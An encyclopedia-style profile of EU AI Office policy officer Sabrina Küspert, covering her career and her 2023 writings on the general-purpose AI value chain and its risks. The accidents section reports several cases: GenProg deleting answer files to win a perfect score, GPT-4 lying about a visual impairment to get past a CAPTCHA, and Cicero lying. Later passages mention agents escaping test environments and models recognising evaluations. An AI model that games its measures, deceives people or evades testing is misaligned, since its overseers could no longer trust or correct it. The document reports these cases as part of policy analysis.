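# Sabrina Küspert: from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung to the EU AI Office

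## Education and career, as institutional profiles record them

Sabrina Küspert is a policy officer at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models such as those that run ChatGPT. According to *Sabrina Küspert*, an undated biography on the website of the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, she works on the governance of these models and on putting the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, into practice. She was working outside government in 2023 when she co-wrote an article on who controls a general-purpose model once it is on the market, and a longer report on the risks such models pose. Both addressed the people then negotiating the AI Act. She later negotiated the Act for the Commission, and then joined the AI Office.

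Sabrina Küspert argued in print for EU rules on general-purpose AI and then helped make and apply them. Four institutional biographies outline her education and career. They are short and mostly undated, and they share enough phrases that Küspert probably supplied much of the text herself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be.

### General-purpose AI and the EU's law on it

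An AI model is the trained core of an AI system, the part that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Companies used to train most models for a single job, such as spotting fraudulent payments. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into products that its developer never planned. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, added that these models are very large, that their inner workings are hard to explain, and that they can have abilities their makers did not intend. Building one takes so much data, computing power and scarce talent that few companies try, but many more build on the result. When the article appeared, more than 600 apps were running on GPT-3, an early model from the American company OpenAI. The term "general-purpose AI" comes from a 2021 amendment to the EU's draft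 AI Act, but many researchers prefer "foundation model".

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, could propose it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each decided what changes they wanted. Such a law passes only if both approve an identical text, so negotiators from all three institutions meet in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on one. The Commission has no vote on the final text, but its officials take part throughout the negotiations, defending the original proposal, giving technical advice and suggesting compromise wording.

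The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to final approval. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Council agreed its position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's guidance, its parts apply in stages, with the rules for general-purpose models among the earlier ones. Those rules require a provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, to document the model and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models have heavier duties.

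National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the AI Office, which the Commission set up in February 2024 within its department for digital policy, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Office can evaluate a model, demand information from its provider, require changes and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission's page *European AI Office*, which describes the Office as of 2026. It then had more than 125 staff in six units, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and technologists. One unit handles regulation and compliance and another handles AI safety, while others promote research and the use of AI in fields such as health.

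### Boston Consulting Group

Küspert's recorded career starts in consulting. None of the four biographies names a degree, a university she graduated from or a graduation year.

Her first recorded employer is Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an international management consultancy. All four biographies say she helped set up its Responsible AI practice, a specialist team that advises clients on how to develop and use AI without causing harm or breaking the law. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy gives her title there as consultant. The fullest biography, at the end of the July 2023 report *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), adds that she advised public and private organisations worldwide on emerging technologies. The biographies don't say how long she stayed, which office she worked in or who her clients were. "Helped establish" could mean anything from a founding role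 to a junior place on the team.

### Oxford and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung

After BCG, she researched trustworthy AI at the University of Oxford while she was a fellow at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a think tank in Berlin. EU institutions use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. The Oxford research is the vaguest entry in her record. The Bennett Institute biography gives its subject but no department or position, and the 2023 report mentions only her "stay" at the university. Neither source makes clear whether she took a degree course.

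The name Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) means roughly "new responsibility foundation", though the organisation is legally a registered association. According to interface's *About us*, it dates from 2008, when the financial crisis had convinced its founders that government, business, academia and civil society needed to work on problems together. Around 2015 it concentrated on technology policy, where it saw a gap among German think tanks. Its staff write explainers and policy proposals, brief politicians and appear at parliamentary hearings. Before publishing, they test drafts in workshops with people from companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups.

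In January 2024 Stiftung Neue Verantwortung announced that it would rename itself "interface". It wanted to grow from a mainly German think tank into a European one, with a name that its growing audience could pronounce more easily. Küspert was on her next fellowship by then, so all her work for the organisation appeared under the old name. Interface's page for the 2023 report now lists her and her co-author, Pegah Maham, as former team members.

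The think tank, interface, has a position on the law that Küspert went on to negotiate. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's public lobbying register, interface declared that it advocates European AI legislation with binding rules and effective state supervision for general-purpose AI. The entry dates from two years after her fellowship, but Maham and Küspert had already reached much the same conclusion in their report.

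In 2023, SNV described itself as independent of lobby groups and parties, and funded by a mix of foundations, public bodies and corporate donors. Today interface also says it takes no money from companies directly affected by the policies it works on. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, funded the SNV programme on AI and data science under which Küspert and Maham wrote their report, and co-runs the fellowship Küspert took up next.

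Her biography in the report, which SNV published on 20 July 2023, describes her SNV fellowship in the present tense. It says she was working on general-purpose AI and the role Germany and Europe could play in making AI trustworthy worldwide. It lists her interests as the AI Act, innovation policy and international cooperation, such as through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the two sides coordinated on technology. It does not mention a post at the Commission. It is unclear when the fellowship began, but it had ended by the time Stiftung Mercator wrote a short biography of her, which describes it in the past tense.

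### The Mercator fellowship

Küspert held the Mercator Fellowship on International Affairs from September 2023 to August 2024, the only step in her career for which the profiles give both a start and an end date. According to Stiftung Mercator's *Sabrina Küspert*, her project was called "Global Governance for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", and in it she examined which governance structures could ensure that developers and users of AI act responsibly across the world. The programme, called the Mercator Kolleg in German, has the same biography on its own site, so the two pages count as one source.

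The programme prepares young professionals for careers in international cooperation. Stiftung Mercator and the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a large German scholarship organisation, run it in cooperation with the German Foreign Office. The Studienstiftung's call for applications for Küspert's year, *Studienstiftung und Stiftung Mercator bieten Plätze in ihrem Fellowship-Programm* (2022), offered 20 places. Fellows choose a subject and spend the year working on it in two or three international organisations, while also attending seminars on international affairs and leadership. They receive €1,800 a month while abroad, and the programme has further funds for travel, conferences, coaching and language courses. This makes it more like a series of work placements than a research grant, and a natural route from a think tank into an international institution.

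The call also contains the best available clue to her education. It was open to graduates whose last degree was no more than five years old, and applications closed on 15 December 2022. If the organisers kept to their rule, Küspert had a university degree and had completed her most recent one no earlier than the end of 2017. Given the deadline, she would also have applied before either of her 2023 publications came out, so she was already interested enough in the international governance of AI to commit a year to it.

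### From the negotiations to the AI Office

Her first role at the Commission was as a "Seconded Policy Expert", negotiating the AI Act on its behalf. Seconded staff work at another organisation for a fixed period, usually while their original employer continues to employ and pay them. The Commission takes in many seconded experts, most of them from national ministries and agencies, to work alongside its permanent officials. Of the four biographies, only the Bennett Institute's mentions the secondment, and it does not give the dates or name the organisation that lent her.

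Küspert's July 2023 biography lists her at SNV and Oxford. The negotiators reached their political deal that December, and legal and technical work on the text continued into the spring of 2024. Unless she negotiated for the Commission earlier and the other biographies omit it, the secondment must have begun in the second half of 2023, and would have overlapped with the Mercator year.

The public record does not show whether the Commission was one of her Mercator placements. The format would allow for it, and the subject fits, but Stiftung Mercator does not name the organisations that hosted her, and the Bennett Institute biography omits the fellowship. The word "seconded" is also slightly awkward for a fellow on a stipend, who has no employer to lend her out, although people do use the term loosely. She may have had a separate arrangement, for instance with a German public body. The answer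 bears on who paid for her work on the law.

The date of her move to the AI Office is just as imprecise. She cannot have joined before February 2024, when the Commission created it, and she was there by the spring of 2025. She is a policy officer, an ordinary, non-managerial title at the Commission for staff who prepare and coordinate policy in a given area. Her area is general-purpose AI, which places her close to the Office's most distinctive powers. The biography does not name her unit, so it is unclear whether she deals with providers directly, drafts guidance or does something else.

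Her latest dated appearance in the post was on a panel in Cambridge on 7 May 2025. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *The AI value chain* (2025) lists "Sabrina Küspert, EC AI Office" among the speakers at a two-day workshop that the institute held with the OECD. The workshop was about the chain of companies between an AI model and its final users, the subject of her article two years earlier. Her session covered AI's economic and social effects and how governments can limit its risks while ensuring that society as a whole benefits. The other speakers came from the OECD, the BBC, University College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme, and the economist Diane Coyle chaired. The institute's undated biography of her probably dates from the same event, which would make it about a year and a half old. Whether she still holds the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

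## The February 2023 article on who controls a general-purpose model

On 10 February 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society, published *The value chain of general-purpose AI* on its blog. Küspert and colleagues argued that lawmakers need to understand the value chain, the companies between a model and its final users, so they can assign each duty to the company best able to carry it out. What each company can do depends largely on how the model's developer releases it.

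Both of Küspert's co-authors worked on EU AI policy from outside government. Nicolas Moës, an economist, worked at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. An undated OECD profile, *Nicolas Moës*, describes him as The Future Society's Director for European AI Governance and as a Belgian representative on two committees that write AI technical standards. He has since become the organisation's executive director, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*, and his committee work ended in 2024.

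Connor Dunlop was the Ada Lovelace Institute's European Public Policy Lead by October 2023, when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about the talks for *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*. He probably already had that job in February. Before joining, he led the AI Act work of a team in EU public affairs, according to the institute. Another undated OECD profile, *Connor Dunlop*, gives what seems to be a later title, EU and Global Governance Lead. It describes his research as covering the same value chain, from checks before a model goes on sale to monitoring afterwards.

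### API access and open-source release

The article's premise that many companies depend on models only a few can build still holds. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company that turns such a model into a recruitment tool knows how employers will use it, but may know little about how the model was trained. The model's developer has that knowledge but cannot predict every product that others will build. The law has to divide the duties between them because neither can sensibly carry them all.

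How it can divide them depends on how the provider releases the model. With API access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and downstream developers (the companies that build products on it) send inputs and receive outputs over the internet. With an open-source release, the provider publishes all or part of the model for anyone to download and change. API access therefore requires a continuing connection between the two companies, while an open-source release may require only one download.

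A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular job.

| | API access | Open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The provider keeps the model and sets the conditions for access | The provider loses control over later use |
| Computing power | The provider supplies it along with the model | Downstream developers must find their own, and some cannot even load the model |
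| Income | Subscriptions or a charge per use | Mostly indirect, from hosting, support or a paid advanced version |
| Response to misuse | The provider can log use, look for patterns of abuse and cut off access | The provider has no comparable means |
| What a downstream developer can inspect or change | Whatever the provider permits, from outputs alone to fine-tuning | The parameters themselves |

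A company may have good commercial reasons to offer its model through an API or to release it as open source. An API provider can study how customers use its model and improve it without giving away its intellectual property. An open-source provider can adopt outsiders' improvements, and may attract investors and researchers who already know its technology.

For everyone else, the choice between API access and open-source release is a trade-off. API access makes it easier to limit harmful content, but it concentrates control in the most powerful companies. Open-source release lets more people study and adapt a model, but by early 2023 it had led to racist and sexist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. Open models may also lack long-term support, while closed ones can lock customers in to one supplier, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

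### A flaw in DALL-E and in Stable Diffusion

The article compares DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI offered through an API, with Stable Diffusion, a very similar model that Stability AI and Runway released openly. Suppose researchers discovered the same flaw in both, such as a prompt that reliably produces degrading pictures of real people.

OpenAI could correct DALL-E on its own servers, and the correction would reach every user at once. A company that had built a product on DALL-E could filter the pictures its customers received but could not repair the model. If OpenAI were slow or unwilling to act, that company could only complain or find another supplier.

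Stability AI could publish a corrected version of Stable Diffusion, but only people who chose to install it would get the correction. A downstream developer with enough skill and computing power could correct its own copy without waiting for Stability AI, and could share the result. Anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw could keep the old version indefinitely.

The pair also shows a limit of API control, since a user whom OpenAI blocks can switch to the open model. Küspert and colleagues noted that developers often imitate models first offered through an API and release the imitations openly. They cited an estimate by Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI lead, that no laboratory was more than two to six months ahead of the others. On that estimate, keeping a model behind an API would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months at most, though it would still protect users of that model.

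### Three problems for product law and five questions for lawmakers

The draft AI Act followed the pattern of EU product law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against safety requirements before selling it. The article gives three reasons why this pattern fits general-purpose models badly:

- **The value chain is complex.** Several companies share control, in proportions that vary with the release, and a model can show new abilities during its lifetime. It is therefore hard to say who should be responsible for what.
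- **The models have many functions.** Product law assumes an "intended purpose", the use for which the maker designed the product. A general-purpose model has no single one.
- **Release strategies differ sharply.** Risks reach users in different ways through an API and through a download, so one set of rules for both is hard to write.

The first and third reasons overlap, since differences in release help make the chain complex. The problem of purpose is separate from both, because even a single company that built the model, sold it and ran every product based on it could not list all the uses in advance.

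The article then lists five challenges for lawmakers, each phrased as a question. Lawmakers need a definition that captures degrees of generality, and the article suggests that a temporary code of conduct might help until researchers can measure generality better. They must distinguish volunteers who share their work from companies that use open-source release as a commercial strategy. Their rules must also outlast current business models, and the article lists seven others that might spread, including marketplaces for models and models trained for a single client.

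The fourth challenge is oversight. Governments need their own technical experts, and possibly a way for academics and civil society to inspect models independently. The last challenge is giving the people AI affects a say, including groups that policymakers usually leave out.

These are mostly questions, and the article contains no draft legal wording. The three stated that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their organisations. The article is therefore good evidence of what Küspert was willing to sign in early 2023, but it does not show which of the three contributed which idea.

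### Should the same requirements apply to both routes?

The article's firmest recommendation is that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same however a company releases its model. Different requirements would distort the market. If only API providers had to test their models, for example, a company could save money by releasing its model as open source instead, without making it any safer.

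Open-source developers can correctly object that they cannot control what others do with their models. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers who let others download a model's weights cannot shut down the systems people build with them. Licence terms give developers little control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

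Küspert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that compliance and enforcement methods would have to differ between business models, even if the requirements did not. They gave no examples, but staged release would be one. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* advises developers to start with restricted access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. This would let an open-source developer meet the same standard as an API provider, but the developer would have to do so before publishing the weights.

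The reply is weaker for duties that continue after release, such as stopping misuse or withdrawing a faulty version. An open-source developer cannot do those things, whatever methods it uses. Lawmakers would have to excuse it from such duties or demand more proof of safety before release, which could prevent some releases. The article does not choose between these options. However, it recommends equal treatment for design, quality and reliability, which developers can largely test in advance, so the objection limits the recommendation more than it refutes it.

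### The seven scenarios of the CEPS paper

The article built on earlier work. Five months before, Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, had criticised the draft Act for assuming a simple line from one provider to one user. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, published their paper, and Küspert and her co-authors listed it among the sources for their comparison of release strategies. It describes seven arrangements:

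1. A company builds a system for its own use, such as a warehouse operator that assigns tasks to its workers.
2. A contractor builds a system for a client, such as a fraud detector for a bank.
3. A company sells access to a finished system through an app or API, as with commercial facial recognition.
4. A vendor sells software that trains a model on the customer's data, such as the programs some American colleges use to set tuition prices.
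5. A vendor sells a product that goes on learning from its users, such as the voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa.
6. One company trains a model and another fine-tunes it, for instance to answer questions about insurance.
7. A company combines systems from several developers, as in software that monitors students during exams.

For each arrangement, Engler and Renda asked whom the draft would hold responsible if the system counted as high-risk, a category that covers uses such as recruitment and biometric identification. One awkward result was that a contractor could build an entire system and avoid the provider's duties, because its client would put it into use. With software like the tuition programs, neither the vendor nor the customer could check the whole system alone, because the vendor would control the code and the customer would control the data.

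The 2023 article covers fewer of these arrangements. API access corresponds to the third, and adapting an open model resembles the sixth. The article explains more fully why a company would choose one route over the other. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to discourage the use of general-purpose models through APIs in high-risk systems, because the company responsible for the system could not fully observe or control the model inside it. They also wanted an explicit exemption for placing open-source systems online. Both proposals would make a model's legal treatment depend on how it was released, whereas Küspert and her co-authors wanted the main requirements to apply regardless.

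### How later work uses and revises the idea

The distinction between API and open-source models is still a convenient starting point, and the Bennett Institute for Public Policy cited the article for this distinction in a background note to the 2025 workshop where Küspert spoke. Newer work tends to treat release as a scale. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses one that runs from fully closed models through staged and restricted access to fully open ones. *Beyond the Binary* suggests using the middle of that scale for models that exceed set safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, which developers could let only verified researchers download. Küspert and her co-authors had acknowledged that the two routes blur, but they organised their comparison around the extremes.

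The case for dividing duties has held up better. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that no single company sees the whole chain, and that the companies adapting models for actual use are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, the chain in the final AI Act has three layers: model providers, system providers, and the organisations that deploy or otherwise operate the systems.

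Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a fuller test for assigning duties, based on who controls the relevant part of a system, who can foresee the harm, who profits, and who has the means to act. He argues that the final Act relaxes some duties for open-source models because their developers lose control over later use. That explanation is incomplete, because the relaxed duties include documentation, which a developer can write without that control.

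Other researchers object that the chain starts too late. Attard-Frost and Widder (2023), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, reviewed 67 sources and argued that the chain should include the workers who label data, the energy and water that data centres consume, and the minerals in their hardware. They criticised the EU's draft rules for covering software but not hardware. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) is also broad, with categories for capital and talent as well as models and applications. These wider maps help to trace who bears the burdens of AI, but they do little to show who can repair a faulty model.

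AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pose a harder problem for the 2023 analysis. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, which Moës now leads, point to risks that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. With DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, one can identify the flawed model and then ask who can correct it. When the harm comes from several companies' agents interacting, there may be no faulty model to correct, and it is unclear whether any model provider is responsible.

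## The July 2023 report with Pegah Maham on nine kinds of risk

SNV published *Governing General Purpose AI*, a 47-page survey of risks for policymakers by Maham and Küspert, on 20 July 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act. The report covers what can go wrong with general-purpose models, whereas Küspert's article on release, five months earlier, dealt with who controls them.

Pegah Maham was SNV's project director for artificial intelligence and data science. She was mainly interested in measuring and forecasting progress in AI, according to DLD's *Pegah Maham*, a speaker profile from a 2023 technology conference. She had also studied the movement of AI specialists into and out of Germany. She later joined Google DeepMind, where she develops policy on the risks of the most advanced models, according to MATS's *Pegah Maham*, an undated page from a research programme where she is a mentor.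 Her group studies "loss of control", which includes AI that improves itself and AI with the wrong goals. Maham thus works for a provider subject to the rules that she and Küspert argued for, while Küspert went to the AI Office, which enforces them.

### Three categories with three risks each

| Unreliability | Misuse | Systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotypes | Cyber crime | Concentrated economic power and inequality |
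| Misinformation and privacy violations | Biosecurity threats | Ideological homogenisation |
| Accidents | Politically motivated misuse | Change faster than society can adapt |

The categories differ in the source of the harm. An unreliable model does something that nobody intended. In misuse, somebody deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Systemic risks, in this report, come from the fact that a few companies build the models and everyone else adopts them quickly. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.)

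The separation matters because solving one problem does not solve the others. A perfectly reliable model would still write a fraudulent email for a criminal who asked for one, and probably a better one than a less reliable model would. Even if nobody misused the model, its developer could gain power over the thousands of businesses that depended on it. A policymaker who worked only on making models reliable would leave six of the nine risks unaddressed.

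Maham and Küspert acknowledged that the categories overlap. An unreliable model can help spread disinformation, for example, and biased training data can worsen economic inequality. Under both misinformation and society's failure to adapt, they cited the reported suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot.

### Discrimination, misinformation and privacy

The report's clearest numbers are about stereotypes. Bloomberg journalists compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with the make-up of American professions. Women were 39% of doctors but appeared in 7% of the images of doctors. For judges, the figures were 34% and 3%. This is good evidence that a model can exaggerate a stereotype as well as repeat it. It is weaker evidence of discrimination, meaning unfair decisions about real people. On discrimination, the report relies more on hypothetical cases, such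 as a model that links professional qualifications with ethnicity.

The report describes several real incidents of misinformation. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it produced made-up facts, formulas and articles. A lawyer in New York used false legal research from ChatGPT and said its apparent competence had convinced him. Maham and Küspert concluded from such cases that better models could make the problem worse, because people who usually get good answers stop checking them. They also cited a study in which a model tended to answer less accurately when the user seemed less educated.

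Accurate output can also do harm. Models can memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data and reproduce them. This information is spread across the model's parameters, so a developer cannot simply search for somebody's name and delete the entry.

### Accidents and the alignment problem

The chapter on accidents, together with the introduction to unreliability before it, is the fullest statement on AI alignment that Küspert has co-written. Its premise is that there is "currently no solution" that ensures general-purpose models reliably behave as intended. For models that pursue goals, the difficulty includes making those goals match human ones, which researchers call the alignment problem.

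The problem arises because developers make these models by adjusting parameters until the output scores well in training, rather than by writing rules for the model to follow. The result is too complex for even the developers to interpret. Testing helps only in part, because nobody can try every possible input, and good behaviour in the tested cases does not guarantee it elsewhere. Maham and Küspert quoted an admission by Anthropic, one of the leading developers, that "we do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well".

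Such a failure becomes an accident when the model is connected to something in the real world. A factory robot might fail to recognise a worker, or a model that helped run a power grid might cause a blackout. Nobody had yet put general-purpose models in charge of critical systems on that scale, so Küspert and Maham extrapolated from smaller incidents, such as threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users. They expected competition to increase the danger. If a model does better than people most of the time, a company or country may reduce human oversight to keep up with its rivals, even though the model still fails occasionally.

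The chapter describes three sources of failure. The simplest is unusual input. Certain strings of text, called "glitch tokens", made ChatGPT give bizarre answers to questions it normally handled well. Similarly, image classifiers can misidentify a picture after changes that a person would hardly notice.

Another source is reward misspecification, in which a system achieves exactly what its designers measured but not what they wanted. The report's example is GenProg, a program for repairing faulty code, which was scored on how closely its output matched a set of correct solutions. GenProg deleted the files containing the solutions and produced no output, so there was no difference to find and it received a perfect score. The report also gives a hypothetical medical example. A dosing system that aims for the right drug concentration at the moment of measurement could learn to give a surge just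 beforehand, leaving the patient with the wrong level the rest of the time.

GenProg makes the idea easy to understand, but it isn't a general-purpose model. It found its repairs through simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method the chapter discusses at that point. The example shows that optimising a flawed measure can go wrong, but not how often this happens in models like GPT-4.

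The most serious source of failure is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as gaining money, computing power or influence over people, which would help a system achieve almost any other goal. A capable system might therefore pursue them even if nobody had told it to, and might deceive or threaten people who stood in its way. Küspert and Maham took this argument largely from other researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said that the evidence so far came from early experiments.

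Küspert and Maham gave two examples of deception. During an evaluation, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps bots off websites. It told an online worker that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the test for it. The model's notes to itself included an instruction not to reveal that it was a robot. In the other example, Meta's Cicero, which played the strategy game Diplomacy against people, explained an outage by writing that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

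The GPT-4 case is much stronger than the Cicero case, because the lie helped GPT-4 complete its task and its notes show why it lied. Cicero may only have been imitating how human players chat. Neither model was trying to gain power, so both examples support only part of the argument about instrumental goals.

All of these failures become more dangerous as models gain agency, by which Küspert and Maham meant the ability to plan over longer periods with fewer instructions on how to reach a goal and less human oversight. They wrote that growing capability and agency were "leading to concerns over catastrophic or even existential risks". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. They cited British and American government documents, a public statement from the Center for AI Safety and an essay by Bengio. Küspert was thus willing to present existential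 risk to legislators as a serious concern, though she and Maham gave no probability or date of their own.

### Misuse by criminals and governments

A general-purpose model is dual-use, meaning that the same abilities serve good and bad purposes. Instead of building their own, criminals can download an open model, steal a closed one or "jailbreak" it, which means wording a request so that the model's safeguards fail.

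Maham and Küspert expected models to make fraud cheaper and more convincing, because a model can imitate a person's style and adapt a message to each victim. But they were unsure how much models would add to attacks on computer systems, partly because criminals could already buy malicious software cheaply. They were also concerned that models could make specialist knowledge relevant to biological weapons easier to find and understand, a risk OpenAI had acknowledged with GPT-4.

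Politically motivated misuse includes disinformation and surveillance. A Russian "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 American presidential election had a monthly budget of more than a million dollars. With a model to write the posts, groups with far less money could run similar campaigns, and early experiments had found GPT-3 about as persuasive as people on political topics. Surveillance also becomes cheaper. Older software often missed irony and context, so governments needed many people to read what citizens wrote, but general-purpose models can do much of that reading.

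### Power, values and the speed of change

In the chapter on economic power, Küspert and Maham add to the February article's account of dependence on a few developers. Companies that build on the models also need computing power to run their products, often from a cloud market led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Küspert and Maham also write that if models replace workers, income could shift from wages to the owners of the technology. Poorer countries might suffer most, because they have less capital and depend more on industries that employ many people.

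Ideological homogenisation is the least familiar of the nine risks. Developers usually fine-tune a model using human feedback or a list of principles, which requires them to take positions on contested questions. Those positions then reach hundreds of millions of users. One study found that ChatGPT's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, were closest to the Greens'.

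Maham had also run a small test. When she asked ChatGPT why rent caps were bad, it listed only arguments against them, but when she asked why they were good, it gave both sides. The test is one of the few pieces of first-hand evidence in the report, though a single pair of questions cannot establish a general bias. Küspert and Maham also saw a problem with the obvious remedy of letting users choose a model's values, since each user may then get a model that confirms what they already believe. They did not propose a way to avoid both biased models and models that reinforce users' existing beliefs.

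The last systemic risk is that people adopt AI faster than society can adapt. Maham and Küspert thought that models could bring benefits comparable to those of the steam engine or electricity, but that workers might not have time to retrain, or governments to strengthen the social safety net. Some schools and universities had responded to ChatGPT by banning it. Some people had formed romantic attachments to AI companions and were distressed when the company that made them changed the software.

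### What the authors wanted governments to do

Maham and Küspert wanted a strong AI Act with direct obligations for providers of general-purpose models, because they did not expect companies to deal with the risks adequately on their own. The February article had already explained why a model's developer is often best placed to make it safer. In July, they added that a company left to regulate itself has too little reason to prevent harm, since much of it would fall on users, other businesses and the public.

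They pointed to European Parliament proposals that would require providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout development and to involve independent experts in evaluating their models. The proposals would also have an AI Office monitor the models and report on them every year.

Maham and Küspert argued that the AI Act would not be enough. They suggested education for decision-makers and the public, redistributive policies, industrial policy for trustworthy AI, funding for research on AI ethics and safety, and international agreements. These measures suit the risks the report maps, since testing models before release won't retrain workers or narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. However, the report lists them in a single sentence, without estimating their costs or matching each one to a risk.

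The report's main weakness as advice is that Maham and Küspert tell policymakers to weigh and prioritise the risks but offer no ranking or probabilities. A minister with a limited budget would learn that both stereotyped images and engineered diseases deserve attention, but not how to divide the money between them. The evidence is also uneven. The 240 footnotes range from academic papers and government documents to news stories and tweets, and most of the incidents show that a harm can happen rather than how common it is. This was a reasonable choice for a survey written during a fast-moving negotiation, and Maham and Küspert called their map a starting point.

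### Similar maps since 2023

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under a mandate from governments, has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which correspond closely to the three categories of 2023. No available source shows that its writers took the division from Maham and Küspert, and they could have reached it independently, since it is a fairly natural way to organise the subject. Interface, the former SNV, reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition, but the division was already in place by then.

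The surveys differ more in what they put in each category. *Governing General Purpose AI* treats privacy violations as a form of unreliability, whereas the 2025 survey treats them as a systemic risk. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the 2025 survey, the survey's systemic risks also include environmental damage and the global divide in AI research. The 2023 map has no separate category for the environment. The response also argues that reliability and safety are related but different, a distinction that Maham and Küspert had partly made by separating unreliability from misuse.

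The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the three categories but concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. Its only chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Concentrated economic power and ideological homogenisation, two of the three systemic risks in the 2023 report, have no chapter of their own.

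Risto Uuk and colleagues used a more systematic method for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), reviewing 86 documents to arrive at 13 categories of risk, all of which they call systemic. These include discrimination and loss of control, which Maham and Küspert had placed under unreliability, so the two works use "systemic" differently. The broader 2024 taxonomy is a better guide to what researchers have written about, but the 2023 report makes it easier to see why different risks need different remedies.

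### Examples that events have overtaken

Maham and Küspert warned policymakers against focusing too narrowly on current concerns, because AI progress kept surprising experts. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that AI would score 13% on a set of mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. Leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

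The report's examples of AI agents are now its most outdated part. In 2023, users gave a program built on GPT-4 the goal of destroying humanity. It researched nuclear weapons, posted tweets to win supporters and tried to recruit another AI agent, but it was far from able to carry out its plan. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies.

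Küspert and Maham's doubts about the misuse of AI to attack computer systems are also out of date. An AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups now use AI in their operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

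The central claim of the accidents chapter, that developers cannot guarantee a model will behave as intended, is still true and has aged better than the chapter's examples. Testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested, a problem the 2023 report did not mention. A model could therefore behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards.

The predictions about work are harder to judge. Maham and Küspert expected AI to affect skilled and creative jobs but gave no number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, though it found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some AI-exposed occupations, such as writing.

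## The EU rules she helped negotiate and now helps implement

When Küspert published her article and her report in 2023, the EU was still deciding how its AI law should treat general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no category for them. It sorted AI by intended use, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for high-risk ones such as recruitment, and adding no requirements for most others.

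The Council addressed the gap first. Its compromise text of November 2021 would have left general-purpose systems outside the Act unless somebody put them to a regulated use. By December 2022 the ministers instead wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk products, and left the details to a later Commission act. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models would be used.

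Küspert's biographies suggest that she joined the Commission's negotiators in the second half of 2023. By then the Council and the Parliament had both decided to cover general-purpose AI, but the form and strictness of the rules were still open. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The political agreement that December kept the binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models.

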